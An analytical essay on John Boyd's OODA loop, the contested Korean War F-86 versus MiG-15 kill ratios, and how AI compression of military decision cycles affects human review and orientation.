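# The OODA loop and the claim that faster decisions win, in war, business and AI

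## Boyd's decision cycle and the claim made for it

The OODA loop is a model of how people make decisions in a contest. It is named for its four steps, observe, orient, decide and act, which a pilot, a commander or a firm repeats as the situation changes. John Boyd (1927–1997), a colonel in the United States Air Force, developed it in the 1970s out of his work on fighter combat and spent the last twenty years of his life extending it to conflict in general. Soldiers, managers, trial lawyers and sports coaches have since adopted it, mostly for the lesson that whoever gets through the four steps faster wins. Boyd taught something more complicated, but people now also use the simple lesson to argue for letting AI systems act without waiting for a person to check them.

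### From fighter tests to a theory of conflict

Boyd arrived in the Korean War in March 1953 and flew 22 missions in F-86 Sabres before the armistice in July, without ever firing his guns. He made his reputation afterwards at the Fighter Weapons School in Nevada, where he taught tactics for six years and kept a standing bet of $40 that he could start with an opponent on his tail and win within 40 seconds. He never lost it, according to *On The Making of History*, a lecture by his first biographer (Hammond, 2012). He wrote the first manual of air-to-air combat between jets and then, with the mathematician Thomas Christie, worked out a way to compare fighters by how quickly they can gain or lose energy at a given speed, height and tightness of turn. These calculations influenced the design of the F-15 and the F-16.

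In fighter design, Boyd valued manoeuvrability over top speed. In the Pentagon he argued for a fighter with a top speed of about Mach 1.6 rather than the planned Mach 2.5, because a lighter aircraft would manoeuvre better. In 1974 the Air Force tested two prototypes of a lightweight fighter, the YF-16 and the YF-17. By the usual account the two looked close on Boyd's energy charts, but the pilots much preferred the YF-16, and Boyd attributed this to "fast transients", its ability to switch abruptly from one manoeuvre to another. He gave a similar explanation for the F-86's success against the Soviet-built MiG-15 in Korea. In a later slide he described the fighter he wanted as one that could lose energy quickly as well as gain it, so that its pilot could stay inside a defender's turn or force a pursuer to overshoot.

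Boyd retired in 1975. On 3 September 1976 he finished "Destruction and Creation", an essay of about 3,900 words and one of the few things he wrote in prose. He begins with survival, arguing that people act to improve their capacity for independent action, and that to act well they need mental pictures that match the world. They make these pictures by taking existing ideas apart, which Boyd called destruction or analysis, and by joining parts of different ideas into a new one, which he called creation or synthesis. His favourite illustration in later years was the snowmobile, which an inventor arrives at by combining skis, an outboard motor, handlebars and rubber treads taken from other things. Boyd argued that someone who only refines an existing picture from within will eventually find that it no longer fits.

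Boyd argued that people who never check their picture of a situation against outside evidence go wrong without noticing. He claimed support for this from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the second law of thermodynamics, but the support is weak. Gödel's theorems concern formal systems of arithmetic and Heisenberg's principle concerns the measurement of particles, and neither explains how an air force comes to misread its enemy. Brown and Osinga (2025), in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, an edition of Boyd's recorded lectures, report that critics have called such borrowing "pseudoscience". Boyd's practical point still holds without the physics.

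Boyd's next briefing, "Patterns of Conflict", applied this idea to military history. It began as a 90-minute talk. By December 1986 it had 185 slides and about 21,000 words, according to Slightly East of New (2010), the website of Boyd's associate Chet Richards. Boyd worked backwards from the German campaigns of the Second World War to Sun Tzu, looking for what the winners had in common. The common elements he found were surprise, quick adaptation and the enemy's confusion. His main audience was military officers, and the Marine Corps drew on his ideas for its doctrine of manoeuvre warfare, which aims to disrupt an enemy force more than to wear it down.

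The history illustrates Boyd's theory but does little to test it. Frans Osinga, a former F-16 pilot who wrote the long primer in Brown and Osinga and who admires Boyd, concedes that Boyd used, "or cherry-picked", past battles to confirm patterns he had already seen in the air, and that he relied on secondary sources. Critics also have no definitive text to examine, because Boyd gave more than 1,500 briefings, changed the slides as he went, and formally published nothing on strategy in his lifetime.

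### The four steps

Two fencers, Marta and Paul, show how the cycle runs. Marta sees Paul's front foot move and his point rise towards her shoulder. This is observation. Whether she takes the movement for an attack or a feint depends on her training, how Paul fenced last time and what she expects from a man who is two points behind. This is orientation, the step that gives observations their meaning. She decides to block high, then acts by raising her blade. Her action changes what both of them see next, so the cycle starts again.

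Paul is running his own cycle too. If he meant the high thrust as a feint, he drops his point as soon as her blade starts to rise, then hits her below the arm while she is still responding to the feint. Boyd's followers call this getting inside the opponent's loop, which means acting again before the opponent has finished responding to the last action.

Paul doesn't need faster reflexes to win the exchange, because he knows how Marta will interpret his feint. The faster she blocks, the more reliably the feint works, since a slower fencer might not have moved her guard by the time the real thrust came.

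### What the diagram of 1995 adds

According to Brown and Osinga, Boyd never drew the circle of four boxes and four arrows that most people know as the OODA loop. For about twenty years he drew no diagram of it. He was using the phrase "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s, as Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* recounts, but never wrote down what the loop was, and as late as 1989 he still described it as a simple sequence of steps. Early in 1995 he mailed Richards a pencil sketch and asked him to turn it into a computer graphic. In Slightly East of New's *Influence strategies*, Richards remembers that they argued mainly about the arrows inside the orientation box, over which should be solid or dashed and which way they should point.

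Boyd's finished drawing of the loop appears in "The Essence of Winning and Losing", a four-slide briefing that he dated 28 June 1995. (The Air Force's press cut off part of the drawing in the collected edition of his briefings, and had to issue Air University's *Errata* with the whole picture.) The drawing keeps the four steps in the same order, with arrows that Boyd labelled "feed forward" leading from each to the next. The additions are mostly arrows running in other directions.

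In Boyd's cycle, feedback returns to observation from both the decision and the action. The action also changes the surroundings, which the observer then has to observe again. Boyd labelled the decision "hypothesis" and the action "test". On this view, when Marta blocks high, she is betting that the thrust is real, and the touch under her arm is the result of the test.

Orientation has also grown into the largest box. It now contains five elements, each connected to the others: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and the analysis and synthesis that Boyd had written about in 1976. In a lecture that Brown and Osinga transcribe, he called orientation the most important step "because it drives the whole loop". He explained it with the parlour game in which twenty people pass a message round a circle. The message comes back changed even though nobody cheats,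 because each player stresses some parts and drops others.

Two further arrows leave the orientation box, both labelled "implicit guidance and control". One goes back to observation. Marta watches Paul's hand rather than his feet, because experience has taught her that his feet mislead, so her orientation partly determines the evidence that will later reach it. The other arrow goes straight to action, bypassing decision. After ten years of practice, Marta recognises a simple thrust and her arm moves to block it without her choosing to.

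This second arrow matters for any argument about speed, because the shortest way round Boyd's loop skips the explicit decision and works only for someone whose orientation already fits the situation. Marta can respond in half a second only because she trained for years beforehand. When someone's orientation fits the situation badly, the same short cut leads them to the wrong action just as quickly.

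### The speed claim and what it leaves out

The speed claim is that the side that completes its decision cycle faster wins the contest. Hardly anyone would dispute the milder version, that a faster cycle helps if everything else is equal, but the strong version became influential. In 1996 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote it into *Joint Vision 2010*, a statement of long-term defence policy, where they promised that US forces would go through the four steps "much more quickly than our opponents". General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq in 2003, attributed his success to getting inside the enemy's decision cycle.

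Boyd gave some grounds for the claim that faster decisions win. He urged his audiences to work at a faster tempo than the adversary, and the closing maxims of "Patterns of Conflict" include compressing one's own time and stretching out the enemy's. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, traces the idea to Boyd's early, tactical insight that the pilot who cycled faster had a decisive edge. Anyone who heard Boyd before 1995, when he presented the steps in a simple sequence without the drawing, could reasonably have concluded that speed wins.

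The claim that faster decisions win is only a fragment of what Boyd put on his slides. On tactics, he advised going through the four steps "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity" than the other side. The speed claim leaves out inconspicuousness and irregularity, which affect what the opponent can make out, as do most of the other means he lists, including ambiguity, deception and novelty. These are meant to open a gap between the events the adversary sees or imagines and the events he must respond to in order to survive. An enemy in that position has trouble orienting himself at all, and Boyd expected him to become confused, then mistrustful, and then to collapse. In Raska's reading of the later briefings, the true advantage lay "not in speed alone" but in disrupting the adversary's orientation.

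Speed could even be the wrong choice, because an opponent can easily time attacks that always come at full speed. Hammond sums up Boyd's recipe as variety, rapidity, harmony and initiative, and defines rapidity as the ability to change pace, which includes knowing when to slow down.

Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* considers a hard case, a contest in which side B has faster loops but misjudges the situation, hurries in the wrong direction and ends up helping side A. It concludes that Boyd would credit A with the "quicker" loop, because A controlled the pace and shape of events. This reading is understandable, but if "quicker" means "in control of events", the quicker side wins by definition. No battle could then count against the idea, and quickness would no longer depend on how long decisions take.

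The aviation historian Michael Hankins makes a more general form of this complaint in *Flying Camelot* (2021), where he writes that the loop is so vague that its defenders and attackers can each find what they want in it. Some people value that flexibility, while others find the idea too general to be useful. Hankins thinks the loop is correct as far as it goes but neither unique nor especially profound, one of many ways to describe how people learn and decide every day. The history of the diagram partly supports him. A defender can answer almost any criticism of the simple circle by pointing to the 1995 diagram, which has so many arrows that it is hard to name a sequence of events it would exclude.

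The best reply is that a teaching tool doesn't have to rule anything out. The strategist Colin Gray praised the loop for its elegant simplicity and wide range. Mike Ryder and Carolyn Downs proposed it in a management education journal in 2022 as a framework for teaching students to reflect on their own practice. After a failed exercise, for example, an instructor can ask whether the crew missed the warning light, saw it but misread it, read it correctly but hesitated, or made the right choice but used the switch wrongly. These faults have different remedies, and the loop's four steps are enough to tell them apart.

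I think that reply succeeds only for the diagram. A checklist can help a crew find its mistake without predicting which of two crews will win. The claim that faster decisions win does make that prediction, and it is specific enough to be proved wrong if we say which speed we mean.

### Three kinds of speed

Cycle time is the time from an observation to the action based on it. If a driver sees brake lights ahead and brakes a second and a half later, her cycle time is a second and a half. This is easy to measure for one person, but it is less clear what to measure for an organisation. The British officer J. P. Storr has even denied that armies have OODA loops, since a real headquarters makes many decisions at once, at several levels. One can still time a single chain of events, such as from when a drone first detects a gun to when a shell hits it.

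Tempo is the rate at which one side acts, relative to the other side's ability to respond. An army that opens a new attack every day against a defender who needs two days to move his reserves has a high tempo, even if each attack took three weeks to plan, because several staffs can plan at the same time. A side can also have a short cycle time and a low tempo. A fencer who only parries may react very quickly without ever making her opponent respond to anything.

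Adoption speed is how quickly an organisation builds, buys and fields new tools. Boyd cared about this too, and Hammond recalls him railing against weapons that took more than twenty years to reach the forces. An air force that gets a new fighter into service in six years rather than twenty may win a war because of it, but adopting it sooner does not make its pilots decide any faster.

"Faster" can describe an army's tempo, the time a person takes to decide, or a country's procurement, and people confuse these meanings without noticing. If an army gained by attacking again before the enemy recovered, that is evidence about tempo, but it does not show that each of its officers should have spent less time thinking. Similarly, fear of a rival country's faster procurement is not in itself a reason for anyone to make decisions faster.

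### A person in, on or out of the loop

Machines can greatly shorten the decision cycle, and Raska describes how this changes the human role in it. Pilots in Korea and Vietnam relied on their eyes, their training and patchy radar, and their reaction times limited how fast they could act. Today software merges data from satellites, drones and radar, suggests what the data mean, and in urgent cases such as missile defence carries out part of the response. He projects that future systems will decide with limited human oversight and act at machine speed under rules people set in advance. He warns that this may push aside orientation, the step Boyd thought most important.

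These arrangements are usually described as having a human in, on or out of the loop. The loop is the machine's cycle from sensing to acting. Engineers used the expression for control systems of all kinds, and it does not depend on Boyd's theory. Suppose a ship's gun finds incoming missiles by radar. With a human in the loop, the gun tracks the target, but an officer must approve each burst. With a human on the loop, the gun fires without approval while the officer watches and can interrupt it. With a human out of the loop, the gun fires and nobody approves the shot or can stop it.

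For AI, human review means that a person examines a proposed action or output and can stop it before it takes effect. An officer in the loop has that power by design, but he may not really examine anything when approvals come every few seconds. An officer on the loop can review an action only if he has enough time. If a gun displays its target ten seconds before it fires, he can look, think and press the switch to stop it. With half a second's warning, he is effectively out of the loop, though officially on it.

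A captain can still make the decision to fire without being consulted at the moment of firing. He may authorise the gun in advance to fire without asking, but only at objects above a certain speed, on a closing course and inside a certain sector, and only while the ship is at general quarters. As with a trained fencer's parry, someone did the thinking earlier. Unlike the fencer, though, the captain has judged a class of cases without seeing the one that arises.

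Waiting for the officer's approval lengthens the cycle time by however long the officer takes. It need not delay the purchase of the gun, and the ship loses tempo only if the attacker can use the extra seconds.

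## The Korean air war as evidence for faster cycles

Boyd and his followers usually illustrated the value of faster cycles with the air war over Korea, where American F-86 Sabres fought MiG-15s. The US Air Force credited its pilots with destroying about ten MiGs for every Sabre lost in air combat. Stephen Robinson, an officer in the Australian Army Reserve, repeated the figure in a 2021 book critical of Boyd's history of land warfare. Hankins later told him that it was almost certainly wrong. In *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, Robinson retracts the figure and reconsiders Boyd's argument without it.

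### How Boyd reasoned from the ratio

Boyd noted that the MiG could fly higher, climb and accelerate faster, and hold a tighter turn than the Sabre. After counting the Sabre's own strengths, he judged the two aircraft roughly equal. Yet in a 1977 interview he gave the Sabre's kill ratio as 11 to 1, his rounding of something between 10 and 14. He accepted that the American pilots had better training and more experience, but he didn't think this could account for so large a gap.

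Boyd found the rest of the explanation in the Sabre's cockpit. A clear bubble canopy gave its pilot a better view than the MiG pilot had, so he could see and understand his opponent's moves sooner. Hydraulic controls, which Boyd compared to power steering in a car, let the Sabre move more quickly from one manoeuvre to the next. These small gains add up in a turning fight. Suppose a MiG pilot rolls left to follow a Sabre, and the Sabre reverses before he has finished rolling. By the time he corrects, the Sabre has changed direction again. Boyd expected the MiG pilot to become confused and panic after several rounds of this.

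Boyd concluded that the American pilots completed their cycles faster and that this explained the ratio. He set aside what performance and training could explain and attributed the rest to faster cycles, without timing either side's pilots. The argument therefore depends on the ratio being accurate, because a smaller gap would leave less for faster cycles to explain. It also fails if Boyd underrated training.

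The Sabre's canopy let its pilot see the enemy earlier, and its hydraulics shortened the delay between moving the stick and turning, but neither made him decide faster. The F-86E and F-86F also had fully hydraulic controls that responded better than those in the earlier F-86A. If the controls mattered as much as Boyd thought, pilots in the later models should have done markedly better than F-86A pilots against the same opponents, but Robinson reports no such comparison.

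The final report of the Air Force's Far East command had already credited its success to superior tactics, experienced and aggressive pilots, and better guns and sights, without mentioning cycles. Boyd's explanation nevertheless caught on. Korea was his most prominent example when he briefed in 1978, and a year later the journalist James Fallows used it to introduce the idea to readers of *The Atlantic*. Boyd's associates William Lind, Franklin Spinney and Chet Richards all repeated the ten-to-one figure, and Colin Gray cited it when he ranked Boyd among the outstanding theorists of strategy.

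### How the ratio fell

Walter Kross, a US Air Force officer who opposed Boyd's reform movement, challenged the 10 to 1 figure in 1985. He reported a ratio of 4.9 to 1 up to December 1952, while Russian pilots were flying MiGs alongside the North Koreans, and 20 to 1 in the last six months of the war, after the Russians had left. Historians with better access to Soviet and Chinese accounts later lowered the overall ratio. Kenneth Werrell put it at 8.2 to 1 in 2005. In 2012 Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson estimated 5.8 to 1 and separated the results by opponent. Thomas Cleaver argued in 2019 that the ratio was almost even. In 2021 Michael Napier rejected 10 to 1 but declined to give another ratio.

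| Source | MiG-15s destroyed per F-86 lost | How the figure varied |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force, official | 10 | |
| Kross, 1985 | | 4.9 to December 1952; 20 in the last six months |
| Werrell, 2005 | 8.2 | 13 in 1953 |
| Dildy and Thompson, 2012 | 5.8 | 1.4 against two elite Soviet divisions; 9.1 against all others |
| Cleaver, 2019 | 1.1 to 1.5 | |
| Napier, 2021 | No figure | Near parity between UN and Soviet fighters of all types |

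Robinson regards the official ratio as thoroughly debunked, and none of these historians defends it, but the table is less conclusive about how far below it the true ratio was. Werrell's 8.2 is still lopsided, and Boyd could have made much the same argument from it. Cleaver's figure is the least reliable, since he gives 1.3 to 1.5 in one passage and 1.1 to 1.3 in another, and attributes both to unnamed researchers. Dildy and Thompson's estimate is more useful because they show where the victories came from, though wartime records can't support its three decimal places (5.835).

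Pilots who fought early in the war described a much closer contest. Captain Dick Becker, who flew Sabres in 1951, said there was "no 14-to-1 kill ratio when I was there" and thought the two sides had fought to a draw in the first year. James Jabara, a leading Sabre ace, told a Royal Air Force audience in March 1952 that the Americans lost one jet for every MiG they shot down. These are impressions, but the pilots had no reason to play down their own side's success.

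### Why claims and loss records differ

A kill ratio divides kills by losses, and air forces record the two differently. They credit kills to pilots, often on the basis of brief glimpses and with morale and publicity in mind. They track their own losses through supply records, because they have to order replacements. Dildy and Thompson therefore trust each side's loss records more than the other side's claims.

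The errors in Korea all pushed the kill ratio up. According to Cleaver, American commanders measured success by the number of MiG kills, as commanders in Vietnam later did by the body count, and they lowered the standard of proof to raise that number. By 1952 they accepted gun-camera film as evidence of a kill even if it did not show the MiG crash, break up or lose its pilot. Losses were also undercounted, because a Sabre that returned to base damaged and never flew again did not count as a combat loss.

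Such errors add up quickly. Suppose a wing claims to have shot down 100 MiGs and admits losing 10 Sabres, a ratio of 10 to 1. If 30 of those MiGs got home and the wing scrapped another 4 Sabres because of battle damage, the true ratio is 70 to 14, or 5 to 1.

The Russian historian Igor Seidov suspects much larger errors. The US Air Force lost 224 Sabres in the war but blamed enemy action for only 110 of them, and Seidov finds the remainder suspiciously high. That is a reason to check the records, but it doesn't show that MiGs destroyed the others, because fighters also crash through accidents and engine failures. Seidov's editor, Stuart Britton, has a stronger reason for doubt. Since the war, he observes, the number of MiGs claimed has steadily fallen while the number of Sabres the Air Force admits losing has slowly risen.

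### Similar aircraft, different opponents

Dildy and Thompson's breakdown by opponent weakens Boyd's argument more than the lower overall ratio does. The Sabres destroyed only 1.4 MiGs per loss against the Soviet 303rd and 324th Fighter Aviation Divisions, but about 9 per loss against all other Soviet, Chinese and North Korean units. If these two ratios and the overall ratio come from the same count, then the two elite divisions inflicted about 42 per cent of the Sabre losses while suffering only about a tenth of the MiG losses.

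The Sabre had its bubble canopy in both sets of fights, and both sets of opponents flew MiG-15s, yet the kill ratio changed more than sixfold. A feature the Sabre had throughout cannot explain a difference that large. At most, it can explain the small advantage that remained against good opponents.

However, the comparison by opponent is also partly a comparison by date, because the elite divisions left early in 1952. More responsive Sabres were entering service over the same period, so better controls may have contributed to the rising ratio. Boyd might also say that 1.4 to 1 is a respectable result for an aircraft that was worse on paper, and that the canopy and controls made up the difference. That is plausible, but it is a much weaker claim than the one he drew from 11 to 1.

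### What else could explain the victories

Pilot experience is the most obvious alternative explanation, and it mattered more because the Soviets rotated whole units. When the 303rd and 324th Divisions went home early in 1952, their veterans went with them, and the 97th and 190th Divisions that replaced them had to learn the same lessons from scratch. China had a different reason to accept losses, because it was passing all its MiG units through the war to give as many pilots as possible some combat experience. It built a large jet air force within four years of starting with a small body of trainees. Napier describes this as giving up short-term tactical success for a longer-term gain.

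The kill ratio includes some MiGs that were shot down before any duel could develop. Seidov found that almost half of the MiGs lost by the 97th and 190th Divisions between January and August 1952 went down while taking off or landing. Sabre pilots crossed into Chinese airspace, often against their rules, to catch MiGs over their own airfields, and the Soviets pulled two regiments back to rear bases to guard the forward ones. As Robinson argues, these ambushes are almost no evidence of who could get through a cycle faster.

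A 1955 University of Chicago study by Dennis Strawbridge and Nannette Kahn noted that the Air Force credited Sabre pilots with many kills in which they never opened fire, because the MiG pilot had lost control and crashed or bailed out. At very high speed the MiG-15 could flip over and enter a spin, a fault the Russians called *valezhka*. Robinson thinks this fault probably accounts for many of those cases and concludes that they had nothing to do with cycles. That conclusion is too quick, because a pilot who dives too fast with a Sabre chasing him may well be panicking, as Boyd predicted. We cannot tell from the crash record whether the aircraft or the pilot failed first.

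American pilots also had better equipment. Werrell lists their helmets, their g-suits (which keep blood from draining out of the head in hard turns) and the A-1C(M) gunsight, which used radar to measure the distance to the target. Many pilots credited the gunsight with their victories in the last six months of the war, while others considered it useless weight. Steven Fino, who studied the automation of fighter cockpits, found that pilots who took the trouble to learn it became more effective. It improved their aim, which would raise a kill ratio even if both sides manoeuvred equally fast.

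Moscow was hiding its part in the war, so it forbade Soviet pilots to cross the coast or fly close to the front, where the enemy might capture them. A damaged Sabre could therefore escape by heading out to sea. Seidov is sure that American losses would have risen sharply without the restriction. Nobody can say by how much, but it must have saved some Sabres.

The MiG pilots' task was to stop bombers and ground-attack aircraft, and on most days they avoided the Sabres if they could. The Sabres fought only MiG-15s, while the MiGs also fought B-29 bombers and about nine other types. Napier refused to give a figure for this reason, and his count of near parity between United Nations and Soviet fighters covers all the types. Cleaver credits the Soviets with stopping American bombers from operating freely over North Korea, as they had for the first nine months. Werrell replies that the MiGs seldom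 came far south of the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. Each side can therefore claim to have done its job, whatever the kill ratio was.

Boyd's own tour gave him a misleading picture of the air war. He arrived for its last four months, when Sabre numbers had recently jumped and Stalin's death had just reopened the ceasefire talks. The Soviets were withdrawing, and the MiG ace Nikolay Ivanov recalled that those who remained tended to avoid combat because nobody wanted to be the last to die. Parton's *John Boyd and Air Power Theory* counts 22 missions for Boyd and Robinson counts 29, when a normal tour was about 100. Parton also says Boyd got credit for damaging a MiG, although by Hammond's account he never fired his guns.

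### Whether training counts as faster orientation

Boyd's defenders can accept most of these facts and keep his theory. Previous experience is one of the five elements in the orientation box of his 1995 drawing, so a veteran should read a situation faster than a novice. When a Sabre dips a wing, a veteran of the 303rd Division already knows what is coming, while a new MiG pilot has to work it out. On this view, training gives a pilot a faster cycle, and the ratios of 1.4 and 9 are what the theory should predict.

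This is a reasonable account of what training does, but it weakens the Korean example. Boyd argued that training could not explain the gap and credited the cockpit instead, so a defender who credits training keeps Boyd's conclusion but abandons his reasoning. Experience also improves things besides speed, such as marksmanship, formation flying and the judgement to refuse a bad fight. Parton takes Boyd to have meant the speed of *correct* decisions, relative to the enemy's. That adds correctness as a second factor, and we cannot determine from a kill ratio which of the two made the difference.

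The larger problem is that this version of the theory could explain any result. If Sabres beat novices by 9 to 1, we can say the Sabre pilots had faster cycles. If they beat the elite divisions by only 1.4 to 1, we can say the elite pilots' cycles were nearly as fast. If the MiGs had won by 9 to 1, we could say their pilots oriented faster. Because of the vagueness that Hankins complains of, no battle can test the theory as long as we judge who was faster only by who won.

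A fair test would measure pilots' speed before they fight. Researchers could use a simulator to time how long each pilot takes to respond to an opponent's change of direction, then have the pilots fly against one another. If the speed claim is right, the quicker pilots should win more often than expected from their flying hours, eyesight and marksmanship. The Korean records contain no measurement of this kind.

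Another of Robinson's reasons for doubt is that Werrell, Dildy, Thompson, Cleaver and Napier all wrote detailed studies of these fights without mentioning the OODA loop. This is weak evidence, since historians can easily leave out a theory they did not set out to test.

### Boyd's answer to Spiller

In the early 1980s Rodger Spiller, of the US Army's Command and Staff College, wrote an unpublished critique of Boyd and sent him a copy. He argued that the OODA loop was based on air combat between the F-86 and the MiG-15, and that classified information might undermine the data. He added that Boyd knew about this information and discounted it.

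Boyd wrote back that the loop came from "work and anomalies associated with evolution and flight tests" of the YF-16 and YF-17 prototypes, not from Korea. He identified the information in question as the University of Chicago's work on the Korean War. Robinson guesses that Boyd meant either the Strawbridge and Kahn study or a 1954 report on the gunsight.

If Boyd was right that the idea came from the prototypes, a wrong kill ratio in Korea doesn't refute it. But the prototypes are poor support for a claim about winning wars, because they showed only that pilots in trials liked an aircraft that could change manoeuvres abruptly. Korea had seemed to supply the evidence from combat.

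Boyd still used Korea as evidence. During the 1980s he stopped giving a kill ratio, perhaps because he had come to doubt it. He told one audience that he would dispel the myth that the MiG was more manoeuvrable, and that the OODA loop gave him a new frame of reference for comparing the two aircraft. In 1989 he said that the F-86 was in a sense the better aircraft, especially when viewed through the loop. In the 1970s he had cited the F-86's success as evidence for the loop, but he was now using the loop to argue that the F-86 was superior. Together, the two arguments are circular unless independent evidence, such as a reliable kill ratio, supports one of them.

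### Winning before the contest starts

Boyd's explanation also assumes that both pilots know they are in a fight. Erich Hartmann, the highest-scoring fighter pilot in history, tried to keep his opponents from knowing. He flew 1,404 missions for the Luftwaffe in the Second World War, mainly on the Eastern Front, and received credit for 352 kills. A 1970 biography described his four-step method, *see, decide, attack, break*, several years before Boyd began to talk about his loop. Robinson's *OODA Loop or Coffee Break?* compares Hartmann's method with Boyd's loop.

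Hartmann learned the method from Edmund Rossmann, an experienced pilot whose wounded arm kept him out of hard turning fights. Rossmann would spot an enemy aircraft, study the situation, and attack only if he thought he could surprise it. Hartmann added a lesson from his first victory, in November 1942, when fragments from the aircraft he had hit damaged his engine and forced him to crash-land. After that he closed to very short range, fired, and left at once. If the enemy saw him coming, he pulled away and waited, which he called taking a coffee break.

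His four steps resemble Boyd's, and they also form a cycle, since he could come round for another pass. But he was not trying to complete it faster than his opponent. An unseen pilot can take as long as he likes to decide whether to attack, because his opponent has not yet begun to respond. Patience even helps, because a pilot who rushes the second step is more likely to attack when he should have waited.

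Getting inside an opponent's loop takes a second action while the opponent is still responding to the first, and Hartmann needed only one. A defender of Boyd could still call Hartmann's attack the perfect case, since the victim never completes the first step of the loop. Boyd did value surprise, and he once told an audience that a fighter pilot should "get in, gun him, and get the hell out" before someone else attacked him from behind. But Robinson argues that if Boyd's idea covers a single unseen pass, it adds nothing to what Hartmann had already said. Robinson also finds a conflict in Boyd's advice, because a pilot needs several rounds of move and countermove to confuse his opponent, and in a crowded sky each round exposes him to other enemies.

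Hartmann's record doesn't prove that his method works everywhere. He had exceptional eyesight, and his Soviet opponents were generally easier to surprise and escape from than British or American pilots. One experiment tested the tactics he described, along with others from the literature, and found them very effective, but it followed only one person playing a commercial flight simulator over eight years.

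Better evidence comes from counting how aircrew lost their fights. Watts's *Doctrine, Technology, and War* (1996), a paper for a US Air Force symposium, collects the available evidence. Mark Hubbard, an American pilot who fought over northern Europe, said that 90 per cent of the fighters shot down there never saw their attacker. Hartmann said the same of 80 per cent of his own victims. Both men were estimating from memory and could not check with the pilots who had been killed.

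The figures from Vietnam are firmer. American fighters had about 600 air-to-air engagements in Southeast Asia between April 1965 and January 1973, with some 190 kills against 75 losses, or about 2.5 to 1. This was very poor compared with the supposed ratio in Korea, and it alarmed the Air Force and the Navy into investigating. According to NDU Press (2020), the US National Defense University's publisher, a study called Red Baron found that many Air Force losces came when MiG-21s attacked from behind, almost unseen. Watts reports that detailed reconstructions of the engagements showed that about 80 per cent of the aircrew shot down, on both sides, either did not know they were under attack or found out too late to defend themselves.

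That 80 per cent includes both pilots who never saw the missile and pilots who saw it just before it hit. The first group had not begun a decision cycle, so they did not lose by completing it too slowly, but a faster response might have saved some of the second. Watts does not say how many pilots were in each group, so the figure cannot show that speed was irrelevant in 80 per cent of the fights. It does show that in most of them the attacker had the decisive advantage before the defender made his first move.

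Later trials supported the same conclusion. In 1977 the Air Force and the Navy flew their new F-15s and F-14s against simpler F-5Es over an instrumented range in Nevada. In the 360 valid engagements from the part of the tests that varied the numbers on each side, the interactions between the pilots mattered about five times as much as the odds or the help they had from ground radar. A simulator test that began in 1981 gave one side a new medium-range, radar-guided missile, over more than 1,200 engagements. That side achieved better kill ratios, but the most important influence on the results was situation awareness, meaning a pilot's grasp of where everyone was and what they were likely to do next.

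Situation awareness sounds much like Boyd's orientation, so these results lend some support to the part of his theory he later stressed most. They support the speed claim much less, because a pilot can know where everyone is without processing anything faster than his opponent. They also suggest a better reason for the Sabre's canopy to have mattered. A pilot with a clearer view is more likely to see the enemy first and less likely to miss him entirely.

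Boyd's lessons in manoeuvre still helped when a defender saw the attack in time. On 4 April 1965 Major Vernon Kulla was flying an F-105 over North Vietnam when a MiG-17 moved in to attack. Before it could fire, Kulla did a snap roll that Boyd had taught him, and the MiG overshot.

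## Orientation and the trade between speed and accuracy

Kulla's snap roll worked because he had judged correctly what the MiG was doing. Had he misjudged its position, an equally quick roll would have slowed him down and might have made him an easier target. A short cycle time brings the action sooner, but whether the action is right depends mostly on orientation.

A wrong orientation also affects what people observe next. Suppose a general is sure that the attack will come from the north, so he sends his drones there. Drones that report twice as fast would give him twice as many pictures of the northern road and still none of the tanks gathering in the south. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, follows Boyd in treating orientation as the most important step and argues that armies that automate the cycle for speed neglect it.

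### The steps AI shortens

Suppose an army is hunting for mobile missile launchers. Analysts watch drone video, notice a long vehicle under camouflage netting and compare it with the launchers they know. An officer weighs the options and orders a battery to fire. The process takes an hour. In seconds, software could search all the video at once, label the vehicle a launcher with 92 per cent confidence, rank it above other targets and propose a battery.

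The software has shortened observing, sorting and proposing, but it may also have skipped a check that depends on local knowledge. An analyst who had spent a year in the district might have wondered why a launcher had stood beside a grain store for three days, and remembered that farmers there cover their harvesters with old army netting. A system that can choose only among military vehicles will label a covered harvester as the one it most resembles.

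*The Evolution of the Loop* (2026), an essay by James Giordano and Elise Annett on a US Army blog, describes AI contributing to every step of Boyd's cycle. Sensors watch continuously, software fuses the data and finds patterns, predictive tools inform the decision, and partly or fully autonomous systems act. Giordano and Annett call the result "cognitive compression", meaning that the time between sensing and acting shrinks until a person can hardly intervene.

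In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) describe how machines first took over much of the acting, with engines and long-range guns, and later much of the observing, with digital sensors. AI now takes over part of orientation, which they equate with statistical prediction, meaning filling in missing information from available data. They equate the decide step with judgment, meaning determining what each outcome is worth.

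This fits the labelling of the vehicle, since the software infers an unseen fact from what the camera shows. But this leaves out part of what Boyd meant by orientation, because experience and culture also determine which possibilities a person considers. An army can therefore speed up prediction greatly without anyone asking whether the list of possible labels should include harvesters.

### When waiting pays

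Extra time lets people correct mistakes, but the situation changes while they think. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe this dilemma in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*. A decision based on one assessment may no longer fit the situation by the time someone carries it out, while a deliberately slower process may miss the chance to act.

A simple model shows how the two dangers balance. It is only an illustration, and its numbers come from no battle or experiment. Suppose a decision made after t minutes succeeds with probability

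e^(-λt) × (1 − q·e^(-kt))

The term e^(-λt) is the chance that the decider's picture of the situation still holds after t minutes, so λ measures how fast the picture goes out of date. The term in brackets is the chance that he has read the picture correctly. An instant decision is wrong with probability q, and k measures how fast further thought reduces the chance of error. The table uses q = 0.4 and k = 0.5.

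| Minutes before acting | Success if the situation changes slowly (λ = 0.02) | Success if it changes fast (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 74% | 28% |
| 2 | 82% | 12% |
| 4.7 | 88% | 1% |
| 10 | 82% | under 1% |
| 25 | 61% | under 1% |

In the slow case, the decider's picture of the situation has an even chance of lasting about 35 minutes. He does best to act after about 4.7 minutes, and if he waits 25 minutes he loses nearly everything he gained by thinking. In the fast case, the picture has a 37 per cent chance of lasting one minute, so he does best to act at once, even though he will be wrong four times in ten.

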